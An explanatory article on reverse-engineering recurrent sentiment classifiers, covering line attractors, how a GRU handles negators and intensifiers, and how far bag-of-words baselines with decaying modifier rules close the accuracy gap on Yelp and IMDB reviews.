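# Testing a neural network's learned mechanism against simple baselines: bag-of-words models with modifier rules

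## What the comparison is and which questions it can answer

Training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody writes the rules the trained network follows, so a researcher who wants to know how it works has to form a hypothesis and test it. One fairly easy test is to turn the hypothesis into a small hand-designed model, train it on the same task, and see how much of the network's performance it reproduces.

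Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) provide a well-documented example in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*. They studied networks that classify customer reviews as positive or negative, worked out how words such as "not" affect the networks, and added a rule for such words to a model that otherwise only counts words. The rule closed about 90% of the accuracy gap between the plain word count and their best network. That number is easy to overinterpret. The networks are of an older type than the transformers behind today's language models, but the task is simple enough that one can follow every step of the inference and see which conclusions the result doesn't support.

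### A model that only counts words

In binary review classification, a program labels the text of a review "positive" or "negative". *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, 2015) introduced the Yelp version of the task, which counts reviews with one or two stars as negative and those with three or four as positive.

The simplest serious attempt at the task is a bag-of-words model. It has one learned weight for every word in its vocabulary and one extra constant, the bias. The score of a review is the sum of the weights of its words, plus the bias:

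score = β(word 1) + β(word 2) + … + β(word T) + b

A bag-of-words model scores the review "friendly but slow" by adding the weights of its words to a bias. With made-up weights of +1.2 for "friendly", −0.1 for "but" and −0.9 for "slow", and a bias of +0.1, the score is 1.2 − 0.1 − 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.3. This score is called the logit. Its sign gives the predicted class, here positive, and the logistic function turns it into a probability, here about 57%. A word's valence is how far it pushes the prediction towards positive or negative, which in this model is its weight.

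"Slow but friendly" also scores 0.3, although most readers would take it as the kinder of the two reviews. The model has no information about word order. This matters most for modifiers, which are words that change the effect of their neighbours, such as the negator "not" and the intensifier "extremely".

No choice of weights lets the bag-of-words model classify all four of the reviews "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad" correctly. To get "good" and "bad" right, it needs β(good) + b above zero and β(bad) + b below zero, so "good" must have the larger weight. To get "not good" and "not bad" right, it needs β(not) + β(good) + b below zero and β(not) + β(bad) + b above zero, so "bad" must have the larger weight. These conditions contradict each other, so more training data would not help. In a long review the effect is usually small, because plenty of other words favor the correct label.

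### A network that carries something forward

A recurrent network (RNN) reads the review one word at a time and keeps an internal vector, the hidden state, which it updates after each word. If h is the hidden state and x stands for the current word, then

h(t) = F(h(t−1), x(t))

where F is the same learned function at every step. At the end the network computes its logit as a weighted sum of the entries of the last hidden state, plus a bias. Some recurrent networks also have gates, learned controls over how much of the old vector to keep and how much to overwrite. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is one of these.

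When such a network processes "bad" just after "not", its hidden state can still contain information about "not", so F can treat "bad" differently from how it would treat the same word alone. The architecture makes this possible, but training may not produce it. The GRU that Maheswaranathan and Sussillo trained did learn to do this, at least on their short test reviews. It responded correctly to "This movie is not awesome. I don't like it." and to a version with "extremely" and "definitely".

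On Yelp, their bag-of-words model classified 93.57% of the test reviews correctly, and the GRU, their best network, classified 95.84% correctly. The GRU made about a third fewer errors, misclassifying 4.16% of reviews compared with 6.43% for the bag-of-words model. The test set held roughly 40,000 reviews (they equate a drop of 0.17 percentage points with 68 reviews), so the difference of 2.27 points is about 900 reviews.

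Modifiers are the obvious explanation for that gap. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, had earlier concluded that networks of this sort mostly count positive and negative words, and guessed that some still unknown mechanism dealt with phrases like "not bad". But a network could also gain by, for example, giving extra weight to the last words of a review, where people tend to give their verdict.

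### Four questions inside "is the mechanism necessary?"

A researcher who finds something in the network that seems to handle "not" will want to know whether it is necessary. That question combines four separate questions, and their answers can differ even for the same network.

| Question | Applied to "not" | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task need word order for this accuracy? | Can a program that ignores where "not" stands reach 95.84%? | The best score that order-blind models achieve |
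| Is the proposed rule enough to reach the network's score? | Does a word count reach 95.84% once "not" changes the weights of the next few words? | The accuracy of an augmented baseline, a bag-of-words model with modifier effects added by design |
| Does this network depend on the part that carries out the rule? | Does the GRU misread "not bad" when someone deletes the trace of "not" from its hidden state? | Ablation: removing part of the internal activity while the network runs |
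| Does the network compute the rule? | If "not" acts at half strength in both models, do their logits shift alike? | Matching interventions on the simple model and inside the network |

The top two rows need only behavioural evidence, which comes from inputs and outputs. The bottom two need mechanistic evidence, which comes from a network's activity and parameters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, makes this distinction.

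If a single order-blind model reaches the target score, the task doesn't need word order. Showing that the task does need word order is much harder, because that is a claim about every possible order-blind model, and the bag-of-words model is only one of them. The bag-of-words model is additive, but a more flexible model could ignore order and still learn that "not" and "bad" in the same review partly cancel out. The 2.27-point gap therefore shows only that adding up word weights falls short of the GRU. It is plausible that the gap comes from word order, but that needs separate evidence.

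Researchers often look for that support by shuffling the words of a text, but the results can be hard to interpret. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, shuffled the inputs of classifiers built on BERT, an early transformer, for many of the tasks in a standard collection called GLUE. Between 75% and 90% of the correct predictions stayed the same. The tasks may not need word order, or the classifiers may not use it. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024), which compares language models with natural and shuffled word order on analogy problems, lists both explanations for such results, along with the possibility that the shuffling left the essential order information intact. The need for word order also varies by task. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, found that a variety of tasks outside GLUE do require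 it.

To test whether the rule is enough, the researcher builds the augmented baseline and scores it on the same reviews as the network. For "not", the baseline might greatly lower the effective weight of "good" when it comes directly after "not", and lower it less the later "good" comes.

Barez and colleagues use "sufficient" in a different sense. They call a component of a network sufficient for a behaviour if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active, and they test this by copying the component's activity from one run of the network into another. An augmented baseline contains no part of the network, so its score is evidence about the rule but doesn't show whether any component is sufficient in their sense.

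**Whether this network depends on the part.** A component is necessary for a behaviour, in the same survey's definition, if the behaviour disappears when the component does. In the GRU the relevant part is a small set of directions in the hidden state, the modifier subspace, into which words like "not" push it. If deleting those directions after every word makes the network read "not awesome" as it reads "awesome", while it still counts valence properly, it depends on them for negation. (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo did find an effect of this kind.)

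A null result would be less informative. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that ablating a feature the network uses may have little effect if there are redundant pathways. If the GRU kept two traces of "not", deleting only one might change nothing.

A network's dependence on a mechanism is also little evidence that the task requires it. A network might learn to handle "not" correctly even if the reviews are so long and blunt that a plain word count classifies them as well as any other method. Ablating the mechanism would then make the network misread "not bad", even though the task doesn't require handling negation.

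**Whether the network computes the rule** is the strictest of the four questions. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes the general set-up for testing this. The explanation, which may be a hand-written causal model, is the high-level model, and the network is the low-level one. One map links the states of the two models, and another translates each intervention on the high-level model into an intervention inside the network. The researcher then checks whether the paired interventions have similar results.

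The augmented baseline has a quantity for how strongly "not" still acts, say, three words later. A researcher can halve that quantity and record how much the logit changes, then move the network's hidden state halfway back to where it would have been without "not" and record the change there too. If the two changes were similar across many reviews and intervention strengths, that would be good evidence that the network computes something with the structure of the rule. The claim should include the range of interventions tested, because a correspondence that holds under mild changes may fail under severe ones.

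### What follows from a match or a failure

If a plain bag-of-words model scores as well as the network, handling context isn't necessary to reach that score. In the 2019 study, for example, the bag-of-words model reached 88.53% on film reviews from IMDB, and the best of four recurrent networks reached 87.96%. Those networks may still have handled "not" correctly and lost the benefit through errors elsewhere, so the result doesn't show that they had no way of dealing with it.

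Such a tie also doesn't show that context is useless for the task, because a better network may still beat the word count. In the 2020 paper, an LSTM, another gated recurrent network, reached 91.59% on IMDB, compared with 89.47% for the word count.

If the plain model scores below the network but the augmented one matches it, then adding the modifier rule is enough to reach the network's score. This nearly happened on Yelp, where the best augmented baseline reached 95.63%. Such a result also shows that the network's way of carrying out the rule is not the only one that works, because the augmented baseline uses only a list of modifier words, some extra weights and a decay, with no hidden state or gates.

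Even if a baseline matches the GRU's accuracy, it does not follow that the GRU works by the baseline's rule, because a model with a quite different rule can score about as well. Zhang and colleagues had trained a linear model on counts of phrases up to five words long, so that "not bad" could have a weight unrelated to that of "bad". The model has no rule for modifiers and no effects that decay. It classified 95.64% of Yelp reviews correctly, an error rate of 4.36%, compared with 5.26% for their own LSTM. The two studies fitted their models separately, so little should be read into how closely the phrase model's accuracy matches the augmented baseline's, but the two rules do give similar results. This should not be surprising, since *Baselines and bigrams* (Wang and Manning, 2012) had already reported consistent gains in sentiment analysis from adding word pairs to simple models.

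*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mistake in research on circuits, the parts of a network that together produce some behaviour. Finding a circuit whose output fits the behaviour shows that such a circuit exists, but other circuits may produce the same outputs from the same inputs. The match is still useful because it removes a serious objection to the researcher's hypothesis, that the rule is too weak to account for the gap.

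If neither model matches the network's accuracy, the hypothesis may leave out something that the network does, or the simple model may be badly fitted. Accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Bad fitting is a serious concern because the reported scores for bag-of-words models on Yelp span 1.4 points, more than half the gap that the modifier rule is meant to explain. The plain model scored 93.37% in the 2019 study and 93.57% in the 2020 one. Zhang and colleagues got 92.24% from raw word counts and 93.66% after a standard reweighting that gives less weight to words found in many reviews. A researcher whose augmented baseline falls short should therefore tune it as thoroughly as she would a network before giving up the hypothesis.

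Partial success is ambiguous in the same way. The best augmented baseline on Yelp finished 0.21 points behind the GRU, or about 80 reviews. The baseline may lack part of the GRU's mechanism, or it may only have needed better training.

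## Finding the hypothesis inside the trained network

To add a rule for "not" to a word count, researchers first have to find out what the network does when it reads "not". The hypothesis began with work in 2019, when researchers worked out how recurrent networks keep a running score as they read a review. In 2020 they searched the best of those networks for words that change how it responds to other words.

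### Adding up along a line

Maheswaranathan and colleagues recorded the hidden states of an LSTM while it processed 1,000 Yelp test reviews. Two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance in these states. In an untrained LSTM the states spread over many more directions, so training had concentrated them in a few. During a review, the state drifted from a central position in one direction if the review was positive and in the other if it was negative. Words like "amazing" and "horrible" pushed it in opposite directions, and neutral words hardly moved it.

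They then looked for states where the network stays put when it receives no input. Such a state h* is a fixed point and satisfies

h* = F(h*, 0)

where the 0 is an all-zero vector in place of a word. A numerical search that started from states the network visits on real reviews turned up about 500 states that very nearly meet this condition. They lay along a single curve, and its main direction matched the readout weights, which turn the last hidden state into the logit. Without input, the network settled close to a fixed point within a few steps. Researchers call this arrangement a line attractor. The position along the line holds the running score of the review.

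To see why this mechanism ignores word order, it helps to replace F by its linear approximation near a fixed point. If Δh is the displacement from h*, then

Δh(t) ≈ J_rec Δh(t−1) + J_inp x(t)

J_rec, the recurrent Jacobian, is a table of derivatives. It lists how much each entry of the next hidden state changes when one entry of the current hidden state changes slightly. J_inp, the input Jacobian, does the same for changes in the input. Starting at h* and applying the formula once for every word of the review gives

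Δh(T) ≈ J_inp x(T) + J_rec J_inp x(T−1) + J_rec² J_inp x(T−2) + …

Every word has a term to itself. No term contains two words, so in this approximation "not" cannot alter the effect of "bad".

Position could still matter, because earlier words pass through more multiplications by J_rec. Along each eigenvector, J_rec multiplies a displacement by a fixed factor λ per step. If |λ| is well below 1, the displacement soon disappears. The time constant τ = 1/|ln|λ|| is the number of words after which about 37% of it is left. In the LSTM, the most durable direction had a time constant of around 1,000 words, the next two had around 100, and the rest had shorter ones. The average Yelp review has about 175 words, so with τ = 1,000 the opening word still has 84% of its effect at the end, and "delicious" counts for almost as much in the first sentence as in the last. This most durable direction also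 runs along the line of fixed points.

Keeping only that direction and treating its λ as exactly 1 turns the logit into a constant plus one number per word, which is a bag-of-words model.

The argument could fail because J_inp depends on the fixed point at which one computes it. If "great" moved the score a lot at the negative end of the line and only a little at the positive end, word order would matter again. Maheswaranathan and colleagues checked samples of 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words at all the fixed points. At each one, positive and negative words pushed the score in opposite directions, and neutral words had almost no effect. The approximation is also only local. It misses the network's next state by around 10%, and these errors build up over a review.

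Later work found this kind of addition in harder tasks. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, trained gated networks to sort texts into more than two classes. With three news topics, the fixed points filled a rough triangle instead of a line, because the network has to track two relative scores. With Yelp's five star ratings, they formed a plane whose two dimensions corresponded roughly to sentiment and intensity, and a word like "okay" counted as evidence for a middling review. In the news networks, a word moved the state by about the same amount wherever the state was, so again word order could not matter much. But in networks trained on an artificial language of "good", "bad" and neutral words, with several ordered ratings, the effect of a word depended strongly on the current state.

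### What shuffling costs

A network that only adds up words should perform equally well on shuffled text. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo shuffled the words of each test review and ran the already trained networks on the result. The GRU lost about 4 points of accuracy, the other two gated networks, the LSTM and the UGRNN, lost a similar amount, and the vanilla RNN lost almost nothing.

The vanilla RNN behaves much like a word counter. It scored 92.96% on intact reviews, slightly below the bag-of-words model, and its output for "awesome" or "awful" hardly changed when "not" or "extremely" came first. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo suspect that vanilla RNNs are hard to train, since in theory they could implement the same contextual mechanism as the gated networks.

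So the gated networks use word order, and the line attractor alone can't account for their accuracy. The 4-point drop is larger than the GRU's 2.27-point lead over the bag-of-words model, so on shuffled reviews the GRU does worse than a model with no information about order. The drop therefore doesn't measure how much word order adds to accuracy.

The extra loss makes sense given how the GRU processes scrambled text. Shuffling might turn "the food was delicious and not expensive" into "expensive the not delicious was and food". A network that has learned to reverse words after "not" will now count "delicious" against the restaurant, while a word counter would still count it in favour. Shuffling therefore removes phrases that the GRU handles well and also creates new ones, which the GRU interprets correctly as English but which don't match the label of the original text.

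A fairer way to estimate how much word order helps this architecture would be to train a second GRU from scratch on shuffled reviews, then compare its accuracy on shuffled reviews with the ordinary GRU's accuracy on intact ones. Training on shuffled reviews would not favor a rule that lowers accuracy on them.

Shuffling also can't show which kind of order matters, because it both separates "not" from "bad" and moves a reviewer's closing verdict into the middle of the text. So the rest of the search had to happen inside the network.

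### A toy language with a known answer

Nobody knows in advance what a network trained on real reviews has learned about modifiers, so Maheswaranathan and Sussillo started with a tiny artificial language whose modifier rules they defined themselves. It had words with valences of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, comparable to "awful", "bad", "the", "good" and "awesome". It also had an intensifier, like "extremely", which doubled the valence of the next word, and a negator, like "not", which flipped the sign of the next four words.

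Under these rules, the text "extremely good the not bad the good awesome" scores zero. "Extremely good" adds 2. The negator "not" reverses the sign of the last four words, so "bad" adds 1, "the" adds nothing, "good" subtracts 1 and "awesome" subtracts 2. A plain word count would give 3.

Networks were trained to output the running total after every word of randomly generated 50-word texts. The trained GRU correctly scored "extremely good" as +2 and "not the the good" as −1. It also had a line attractor, as the sentiment networks did.

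Words with a valence moved the hidden state along the line, while modifiers pushed it off the line. The displacement lasted one step after "extremely" and four steps after "not", as the rules required. During that time, the same word had a different effect on the output. For example, "bad" lowered the total when the state was on the line but raised it when "not" had pushed the state off.

The input Jacobian captured this change well. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo computed J_inp at the state just after a modifier and used it to predict the next word's effect on the output. On average, the predictions were about 92% of the full network's response. They also found the hidden-state directions along which each modifier's trace decayed. Deleting the single direction for "extremely", or the pair for "not", almost completely removed the modifier's effect on "bad".

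This exercise shows that the method can recover a modifier mechanism when there is one. It is weaker evidence about real reviews, for two reasons. The researchers built the search after looking at the toy network, so it is tuned to modifiers of that kind. The toy network also had a correct target after every word, whereas a network trained on Yelp gets only one label per review and has to learn from that what "not" does.

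### Searching the vocabulary of real reviews

In the toy language, modifiers changed the input Jacobian, J_inp, so the search in the GRU trained on Yelp looked for words that did the same. The network receives each word as a vector with one entry per vocabulary word, set to 1 for the current word and 0 for all others. Each column of J_inp therefore corresponds to one word and describes approximately how that word would move the hidden state if it came next.

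1. Put the network in a fixed point h* on the line and compute J_inp there.
2. Give it the candidate word, which takes it to a new state, h_mod = F(h*, x_mod).
3. Compute J_inp again at h_mod and subtract the first table from it. The difference, ΔJ_inp, lists how the candidate has changed the network's response to every possible next word.
4. Reduce the difference to one number, its Frobenius norm, by squaring all the entries, adding them up and taking the square root.

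Maheswaranathan and Sussillo did this for the 10,000 most common words. The distribution of norms had a long tail, with a few words changing the Jacobian far more than the rest. They called every word with a norm above 0.1 a modifier. They describe this threshold as arbitrary but report that none of the results are particularly sensitive to it.

The list contained the words one would hope for, such as "not", "never", "very" and "definitely". It also contained "zero", "two", "worst" and "poisoning".

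The number words "zero" and "five" make sense on the list because "stars" means very different things after each of them in a Yelp review. A linguist listing English modifiers by hand would probably leave them out, so here the search did better than intuition. "Worst" and "poisoning" are harder to explain. They are strongly negative words (people usually write about food poisoning), and they may push the state so far that the network's response to later words changes as a side effect. The norm can't separate that from a useful contextual effect, because it measures any change in sensitivity, including changes that don't affect the logit.

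The search tests one word at a time, so it would miss a phrase that modifies its surroundings when none of its words does so alone. It also starts from a single fixed point, so it could miss a word that acts as a modifier only when the review so far has been very negative.

### What a modifier does to the next words

The norm shows that a word changes something, but a negator and an intensifier can have the same norm. To tell them apart, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo computed what they call a barcode:

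barcode(x) = w · (ΔJ_inp x)

Here w is the vector of readout weights and x is a word that might follow the modifier. The result is how much the modifier changes that word's effect on the logit. As a made-up example, if "bad" lowers the logit by 0.6 on its own but raises it by 0.2 straight after "not", then the entry for "bad" in the barcode of "not" is +0.8.

A barcode covering the full vocabulary of 90,000 words would be unreadable, so the barcodes included only the 100 most positive and 100 most negative words according to a separately trained bag-of-words model. The barcode for "the" was close to zero everywhere. For "extremely", it was positive for the positive words and negative for the negative words, so both kinds counted for more. For "not", it was negative for the positive words and strongly positive for the negative words.

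Each word has its own barcode entry, which is added to the word's usual effect. This rule is looser than "not multiplies the next word by −1", which would make each word's shift proportional to its usual valence. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo point out that it also agrees with earlier findings that an additive effect describes negation in language better than a multiplicative one.

To measure how long the effects last, they gave the GRU a modifier followed by padding tokens, which stand in for words without content. The state jumped off the line and came back within five to ten steps. The return followed an exponential decay with a time constant of 2.7 words after "not" and 1.9 words after "extremely". At these rates, 16% of the displacement from "not" and 7% of the displacement from "extremely" remain after five words.

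These excursions are easy to miss because they lie outside the two directions in which the hidden state varies most over ordinary reviews, which a researcher would naturally plot first. The earlier study concentrated on the large, slow movements and found the counting mechanism. Researchers found the modifier effects only when they looked for changes in sensitivity.

To find out how many kinds of modifier effect there are, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo collected the states produced by all the words on their list, removed the direction of the line, and looked for the directions in which the states still varied most. Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the remaining variance, and together they form a plane called the modifier subspace. Negators are in one part of the plane and intensifiers in another, so the GRU uses the same two directions for both.

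The two components have similar barcodes and differ mainly in speed. A modifier's trace decays with a mean time constant of 2.6 words along the fast component and 4.3 words along the slow one, though both vary considerably from word to word. This difference explains the number words on the list. The word "stars" has a large entry in the fast component's barcode and a negligible one in the slow component's, and "zero" and "five" push the state only along the fast component. In a phrase like "zero stars", the number comes directly before the word it modifies, so its effect doesn't need to last.

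How far a modifier reaches depends on how small an effect still counts. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo describe its scope as tens of words in one place and a few words in another. The second description fits the averages better, since after ten words only about 2% of the trace remains along the fast component and about 10% along the slow one.

The 96.2% only describes where the hidden state goes after a modifier, and a direction with little variance can still affect predictions. Barcodes for the next eight components showed some structure, and Maheswaranathan and Sussillo thought two of those components might make subtle contributions.

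The same analysis gave very similar results for an LSTM and the UGRNN. The vanilla RNN had no clear modifier subspace, which fits with its insensitivity to shuffling.

### The first and last words of a review

Modifiers are not the only contextual effect in the GRU, which also gives extra weight to both ends of a review.

A recurrent network needs a hidden state to start from before it reads the first word, and training sets that state's values along with the network's other parameters. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo were surprised to find that the GRU's initial state was far from the line attractor. The state's barcode explained the distance, because it looked like the barcode of an intensifier, and the state had a large displacement along both modifier components. The GRU in effect starts every review as though it had just processed "extremely", and the extra emphasis fades over the first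 words.

The emphasis on the last words has a different cause. After a word such as "awful", the logit moves by more than the word's lasting valence, then partly returns over about 50 words. If the review ends sooner, the excess still affects the prediction. This effect came from two directions of the hidden state, with time constants of about 7 and 20 words, so about the last 20 words count for more than those in the middle.

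This second effect fits the 2019 study's linear account, because the surplus depends on a word's position and not on its neighbours. That study covered only the slowest direction, where the surplus doesn't appear. A modifier's effect, however, does depend on its neighbours, so no linear approximation around a single fixed point can represent it.

Both effects are real but modest. Removing either of them from the GRU lowered its test accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

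### From the Jacobian to a rule

By this stage the researchers had a Jacobian for every modifier, each with an entry for every hidden unit and every word in the vocabulary. That is far too much to call a hypothesis. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo compressed it with the formula

J_inp(h_mod) ≈ J_inp(h*) + s₁A₁ + s₂A₂ + … + s_P A_P

J_inp(h*) is the network's ordinary response to words, with no modifier in play. Each A is a fixed table of changes to that response and is the same for all modifiers. Each s is a single number for how strongly the current modifier switches that table on. It comes from the position of the hidden state:

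s_p = (h_mod − h*) · m_p

where m_p is a direction in the hidden state. The approximation is bilinear, meaning that the extra effect is proportional to the displacement of the state and also to the input.

They fitted the directions and tables to the actual Jacobians of the modifier words. One extra term captured 83% of the variation in the input Jacobian across modifiers, two captured 96%, and three 98%.

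One term can serve for both negation and emphasis. Suppose "good" normally adds 0.5 to the logit and "bad" subtracts 0.6, and the extra table, after multiplication by the readout weights, has −0.7 for "good" and +0.8 for "bad". The strength is 1 right after "not" and −0.5 right after "extremely", because the two words push the state in opposite directions.

| Phrase | Usual effect | Strength × extra effect | Total |
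|---|---|---|---|
| "not good" | +0.5 | 1 × (−0.7) | −0.2 |
| "not bad" | −0.6 | 1 × (+0.8) | +0.2 |
| "extremely good" | +0.5 | −0.5 × (−0.7) | +0.85 |
| "extremely bad" | −0.6 | −0.5 × (+0.8) | −1.0 |

The strength of "not" shrinks as the hidden state returns to the line. If "bad" comes two words later and the decay has a time constant of 2.6 words, the strength has fallen from 1 to 0.46. The total for "bad" is then −0.6 + 0.46 × 0.8, or about −0.23, which is still negative but less than half its usual size.

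The 98% measures how well three terms reproduce a table of sensitivities for words the researchers had already selected as modifiers, and they used the same words to fit the terms. It is a different measure from the 90% of the accuracy gap that the finished baseline recovered. Some of those sensitivities may have no influence on the predicted class. The fit also covers only states reached from the line by a single modifier, so it doesn't show what happens after two in a row, as in "not very good".

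Still, the formula is a short description of how the network handles context, and someone could build it into a bag-of-words model. Every word keeps its usual weight, and a word that follows a modifier also gets up to three extra weights. Each extra weight is multiplied by a strength that depends on the modifier and fades within a few words.

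## Writing the hypothesis as a word-count model

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo turned the bilinear formula into a classifier by leaving out the hidden state and keeping the temporary changes to the word weights.

### A strength that fades with distance

Their simplest model with modifiers computes the logit of a review as

score = Σ β(t) · (1 + g(t)) + b

The sum runs over all positions t in the review. As in the plain bag-of-words model, β(t) is the weight of the word at position t and b is the bias. This model adds g(t), the combined strength of all modifiers at that position. When g(t) is zero, the word counts as usual. A positive value makes the word count for more, a value between −1 and 0 makes it count for less, and a value below −1 reverses the sign of its contribution.

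To get g(t), the model first marks where the modifiers are. The marker for "not", written μ, is a row of numbers as long as the review, with a 1 at every "not" and a 0 everywhere else. The model then convolves this marker with a filter:

f(s) = α · exp(−s/τ)

Here s is the number of words since the modifier. Convolution places a copy of the filter at every 1 and adds the copies where they overlap. The filter is causal, so it affects only later words. The parameter α sets the size and direction of the effect, and τ is its time constant in words. Each modifier has its own α and τ, and g(t) is the sum of all the filtered markers.

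A program can compute the same values one word at a time. At each new word, it multiplies the current strength of "not" by exp(−1/τ), then adds α if the new word is "not". This strength corresponds to the distance between the GRU's hidden state and the line attractor. That distance also jumps at a modifier and then decays.

Suppose "good" has a weight of +1, and "not" has α = −2 and τ = 4. These are made-up values.

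| Position of "good" | Strength of "not" | What "good" adds to the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word after "not" | −1.56 | −0.56 |
| 2 words after | −1.21 | −0.21 |
| 3 words after | −0.94 | +0.06 |
| 5 words after | −0.57 | +0.43 |
| 10 words after | −0.16 | +0.84 |

In "not good", the word "good" counts against the restaurant. Three words after "not", "good" is no longer reversed but has almost no weight, and it regains its full weight only many words later. A negator with α below −1 reverses signs for τ · ln|α| words, which is about 2.8 words here. The negator in the toy language instead fully reversed four words and then stopped.

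Exactly reversing the word after "not" would need α = −2.57. The filter has its full strength α only at s = 0, the position of "not" itself, and has decayed a little by the next word. With α = −2, "good" therefore stays above 1 − 2 = −1.

### What the rule gets wrong

The model has no grammar, so "not" can change the scores of words it doesn't apply to. In "not good but the staff were friendly", "friendly" comes six words after "not". If its weight is +1.2, it counts for only 0.66, although any reader would stop applying "not" at "but". The two sentiment words together add 0.11 to the score, compared with 2.2 in a plain word count. The lower score is still an improvement, because the sentence is mixed and a score of 2.2 indicates warm praise.

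Nearby modifiers cause a different problem because their strengths add. Suppose "very" has α = +1 and τ = 2. In "not very good", the strength at "good" is −1.21 from "not" and +0.61 from "very", so "good" contributes +0.39. This makes the phrase mildly positive, while "not good" is negative. Multiplying the two effects would give about −0.34, which is closer to what people mean. Training can produce better values, but the two modifiers will still offset each other as long as "very" strengthens "good" and "not" weakens it.

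The model gets double negatives wrong in the opposite direction. The two negators in "never not good" should roughly cancel out, but if "never" has the same α and τ as "not", "good" contributes −1.77, which is more negative than its contribution in "not good".

These errors follow from the equation, and the GRU may not make them, since the bilinear formula doesn't cover several modifiers in a row.

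### Separate weights for modified words

So far, a modifier can only scale the weight a word already has. That works badly for a word like "stars", which is nearly neutral on its own but decisive in "zero stars" and "five stars". If "stars" has a weight of 0.05, even a strength of −4 moves its contribution only to −0.15.

The more powerful models therefore give each word extra weights that count only after a modifier:

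score = Σ_t [ β(t) + Σ_p Σ_m (f_m ∗ μ_m)(t) · β_mod,p(t) ] + b

The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, m indexes the modifiers, and p indexes the sets of extra weights. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo used 400 modifiers and three sets of extra weights, to match the three terms of the bilinear formula. In this model, "stars" can have a usual weight near zero and a large extra weight. If the extra weight is 1.5, a strength of −1 after "zero" shifts the contribution of "stars" by −1.5, and a strength of +1 after "five" shifts it by +1.5.

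This requires far fewer parameters than learning a separate weight for every pair of words. With a vocabulary of 90,000 words, 400 modifiers would form 36 million pairs, even if the model only considered words directly after a modifier. Three sets of extra weights require 270,000 numbers, plus an α and a τ for each modifier. This approach assumes, based on the GRU, that modifiers are similar enough to share these sets.

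### An index that may be missing

There is a puzzle in the printed equation. The filter f_m has an index for the modifier but none for the set of extra weights, so the strength of "not" is the same for all three sets. It can therefore move outside the sum over p:

Σ_p Σ_m (f_m ∗ μ_m)(t) · β_mod,p(t) = g(t) · [ β_mod,1(t) + β_mod,2(t) + β_mod,3(t) ]

Only the total of a word's three extra weights affects the score, so extra weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4 give the same predictions as one extra weight of 0.7. As written, the model can represent the same functions with one set of extra weights as with three.

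When all modifiers share a single set of word effects, each modifier changes words in the same proportions. If "not" affects "good" twice as strongly as it affects "stars", then "zero" must too, although "zero" should matter far more for "stars". The GRU's bilinear formula avoids this restriction because each term has its own strength, so "zero" can switch on one term and "not" another. The word-count model also gives each modifier only one filter, so its effect decays at a single rate, whereas a modifier's trace in the GRU fades at different speeds along the two main components.

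An obvious repair is to give every modifier a separate filter for each set, which would take 2,400 filter parameters instead of 800. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's parameter counts include only two filter numbers per modifier, which matches the equation as written. But their notation is loose elsewhere. The main formula omits the sum over modifiers, and the supplement restores it.

This reading of the formula doesn't establish an error in the code that produced the results. Maheswaranathan and Ramasesh's public code library, *Reverse Engineering Neural Networks (RENN)*, provides tools for training recurrent networks and finding their fixed points, but its description doesn't mention the augmented baselines.

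If the code did follow the equation, the reported accuracies would still be valid, but they would come from an even simpler rule and would no longer be evidence about a three-term mechanism. The closest match in the GRU would be the one-term version of the bilinear formula.

Three redundant sets could still train differently from one. For example, a penalty on squared weights is a third as strong when a total is split evenly over three weights. A researcher could settle the question by training the model with one set, with three sets as printed, and with three sets that have their own filters.

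### The six models and their scores

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo trained six word-count models, starting from the plain one. Two of the additions imitate the GRU's extra emphasis on the first and last words of a review. For these, they put an artificial token at each end of the text and treated both tokens as modifiers. The end token's filter runs backwards, so its effect is strongest on the last words.

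The table gives each model's parameter count, for a vocabulary of 90,000 words and 400 modifiers, and its test accuracy on Yelp and IMDB. "Shared weights" means that modifiers scale the usual word weights, and "own weights" means that they switch on extra ones.

| Model | What it adds to the plain count | Parameters | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bag-of-words | Nothing | 90,001 | 93.57% | 89.47% |
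| Ends, shared weights | α and τ for each end of the review | 90,005 | 93.99% | 89.57% |
| Ends, own weights | The same, plus one set of extra weights for each end | 270,005 | 94.37% | 89.60% |
| Modifiers, shared weights | α and τ for each of 400 modifiers | 90,801 | 94.76% | 89.90% |
| Modifiers, own weights | The same, plus three sets of extra weights | 360,801 | 95.40% | 90.68% |
| Modifiers and ends, own weights | Everything above | 540,805 | 95.63% | 90.75% |
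| GRU | | | 95.84% | 89.63% |
| LSTM | | | 95.05% | 91.59% |
| UGRNN | | | 95.67% | 89.43% |
| Vanilla RNN | | | 92.96% | 89.55% |

If the three sets of extra weights really act as one, the two largest models have 180,000 fewer effective parameters than the table shows.

On Yelp, the smallest modifier model gains 1.19 points with only 800 extra parameters, less than 1% of the plain model's size. That is over half of the gap between the plain model and the GRU. So few parameters are unlikely to have produced such a large gain just by giving the model more freedom to fit the data. That possibility is a more serious concern for the next step, where 270,000 extra weights add another 0.64 points.

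The effects of modifiers and position overlap. Emphasis on the ends of a review, with its own weights, raises the plain model's accuracy by 0.80 points but adds only 0.23 points to a model that already has modifiers. Many of the plain model's errors are probably near the decision boundary, so either addition is enough to correct some of them. How much of the improvement we credit to position therefore depends on whether we add it before or after modifiers.

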